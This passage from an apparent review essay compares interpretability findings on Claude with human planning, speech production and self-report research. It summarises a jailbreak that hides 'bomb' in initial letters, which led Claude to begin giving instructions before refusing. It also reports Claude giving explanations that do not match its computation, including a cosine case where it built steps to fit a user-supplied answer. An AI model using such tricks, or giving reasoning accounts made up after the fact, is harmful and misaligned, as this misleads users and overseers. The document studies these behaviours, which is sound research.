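The novice can now calculate a final speed of 10 metres per second, an average of 5 and a distance of 25 metres. The expert starts from the given quantities and uses the same equations in the opposite order, without first working back from the distance. Simon and Simon's expert was about four times as fast as their novice.

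In *Models of competence in solving physics problems*, Larkin, McDermott and colleagues (1980) reproduced this difference with two computer programs, which accounted well for the order in which people applied physics principles. Chi and colleagues explain that the two strategies can differ in a single rule in programs of this kind. A program working forward chooses an equation with only one unknown quantity, while a program working backward chooses one that contains the quantity to be found.

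Working backward is therefore not a sign of greater skill. Experts probably recognise a familiar type of problem and use a method they already know, but they return to means-ends analysis on harder problems.

Brinkmann and colleagues' tree-climbing network resembles the novice, because each layer goes from the current goal to the step needed just before it. Swapping the layers' outputs confirmed this causally. But unlike the novice, who has to choose an equation, the network had only one possible step back from each node.

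Claude's reasoning on the cosine problem is less like the physics novice's. The novice doesn't know the distance and works backward only to find out which quantities to calculate. Claude started with an answer supplied by the user and derived the cosine from it. This is more like a student who copies an answer and then writes steps to fit it.

### Which likenesses have causal support

The names researchers give to parts of a model can make it seem more human than it is. Simon and Newell warned readers against attaching "magical meanings" to terms such as "search", because they may imagine a little person in the head doing the searching. Larkin and colleagues made a similar point in another paper on physics problems. Hambrick's (1998) summary repeats their example of Molière's physician, who "explained" the effects of opium by its "dormitive property".

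Feature labels carry the same risk, and Lindsey and colleagues call their own labels "very rough interpretations". Interventions depend less on labels, because suppressing the "rabbit" feature changes the line the model writes regardless of what the feature is called.

According to Victor Ferreira (2019), a speaker starts with a goal, such as making a request or providing information, and then settles on a meaning that will achieve it. Claude also had a target before it wrote the second line of its couplet. The evidence is causal, since replacing "rabbit" at the newline changed what the model wrote. But the speaker's goal is the purpose of the sentence, whereas "rabbit" is only the last word of the line, so calling both of them goals makes them sound more alike than the experiments show.

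Claude represented two candidate rhymes at once, "rabbit" and "habit". When researchers suppressed "rabbit", it wrote towards "habit", which is causal evidence that a second candidate was available. Lindsey and colleagues also describe the model as "considering" several possibilities, but no experiment shows that it compared them before choosing.

How people handle alternatives when they speak is also unclear. Victor Ferreira (1996), in *Is It Better to Give Than to Donate?*, tested whether possible sentence structures compete, which should make speaking harder when there is a choice. "I gave" can be followed by "the toys to the children" or "the children the toys", but "I donated" allows only the first order. Speakers found it easier to produce sentences with the flexible verbs, which is evidence against competition. However, Ferreira and Swets cite a 1998 study by Stallings and colleagues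 in which speakers started more slowly when a sentence's word order didn't match the verb's usual pattern, as if two structures were competing.

People seem to explore one possibility at a time when they solve problems deliberately. Simon and Newell describe a system that works serially and holds only a few symbols in short-term memory, and they note that a parallel system might find solutions in quite different ways. The tree-climbing network is one such system, because it traces routes from several nodes at once. Interventions also support this difference.

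People take longer over harder problems. In Ferreira and Swets's first experiment, students waited 3.1 to 3.9 seconds before answering problems that required carrying, and about 2.3 seconds before answering those that didn't. A transformer uses the same number of layers for every token, however hard the problem is. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a system which takes constant time per token "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". Maar and colleagues reply that people also have limited general planning abilities but still plan ahead when they speak, so a model could plausibly use simpler forms of planning.

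The constant-time argument applies to a single token, but a model can spread a calculation over several tokens, much as the students did sums while saying "The answer is". In a pilot study, four others were free to choose their own wording and could have added filler, but they said "The answer is" followed by the sum on all 448 trials. The students gained time by stretching those three words, whereas a model can get more computation only by processing more tokens. This difference follows from the architecture, so it doesn't depend on how researchers interpret features.

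Speakers can stop and correct themselves, and Ferreira and Swets allowed their students to do so. A model can't delete a token, but it can contradict it in the next sentence. Jacopin's evidence that transformers never reverse a choice was weak, and Lindsey and colleagues describe a case in which Claude did. Their prompt hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of other words and asked how to make one. Claude spelled out the word and started to give instructions, then refused when it reached a new sentence. While listing ingredients, it was very likely to continue to the end of the sentence or clause. Telling it not to use punctuation made the trick somewhat more effective.

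Ferreira and Swets cite studies in which speakers tended to pause before major parts of a sentence, apparently to plan what came next. The similarity to Claude's refusal at a new sentence is mainly behavioural. Researchers studying Claude found features for a new sentence that seemed to help start the refusal, but their graphs didn't show the main mechanism, which probably involves attention. The case also concerns whether to answer at all, so it doesn't show that Claude can drop a planned word in favour of a better one.

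Chi and colleagues report that people use means-ends analysis, at least to some degree, in many puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi and river-crossing problems. Researchers haven't found a comparable general-purpose planning procedure inside a language model, although models reuse some parts, such as addition neurons, across tasks.

Human expertise is largely specific to a domain. After seeing a chess position for five seconds, masters remember it far better than novices do if it could come from a real game, but no better if the pieces are placed randomly. Masters also don't search further ahead than novices, and neither group looked beyond about five moves. Chi and colleagues conclude that a large body of accessible knowledge is a major component of intelligence. A model that has separate routines for articles and rhymes may therefore resemble a human expert more than a general problem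 solver. This is only an analogy, because the chess studies measured memory and choices of moves and don't show that an expert's knowledge works like a model's circuits.

### When the explanation doesn't match the reasoning

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly adds 36 and 59. When Lindsey and colleagues asked how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The attribution graph instead shows the separate paths for the sum's approximate size and its last digit, with no carrying. The researchers found the same kinds of features behind "95" in the conversation where they asked for the explanation as in the plain sum.

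Claude's explanation is partly right, since the model does combine the 6 and the 9 to find the last digit. But it describes steps in a fixed order, whereas the circuit's paths run in parallel. Interventions on each path support this account of the circuit, which makes the evidence for the mismatch convincing.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition separately from learning to add, by imitating explanations in its training data, which often describe carrying. This is plausible, but the graph traces the causes of "95", not of the words "carried the 1". To test the suggestion, researchers would have to trace the explanation and see whether it draws on the features that computed the sum. It might not, since some additions in the J-lens results seemed to take place outside the part of the activations that a model can report on.

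People also misreport their reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. None of them gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it had mattered, nearly all said it had not. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people often explain their behaviour using common beliefs about what causes it, so an outside observer would give much the same explanation.

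Claude's answer fits this description, because anyone who went to school could have given it without knowing how the model adds. Researchers have good evidence that both explanations leave out a real cause, but less evidence about where the explanations come from. It is therefore too early to say that Claude and the shoppers produce them in the same way.

However, a person who claims to have carried the one may well be right. Ferreira and Swets's students took about 1.3 seconds longer on average to start answering problems that required carrying, as we would expect if they did an extra step. Those problems also had larger digits, which could explain part of the delay. The physics studies also don't depend entirely on people's explanations of their own thinking. Simon and Simon's subjects spoke as they worked, and the order in which they produced their equations is evidence of their strategy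 even if they couldn't have described it.
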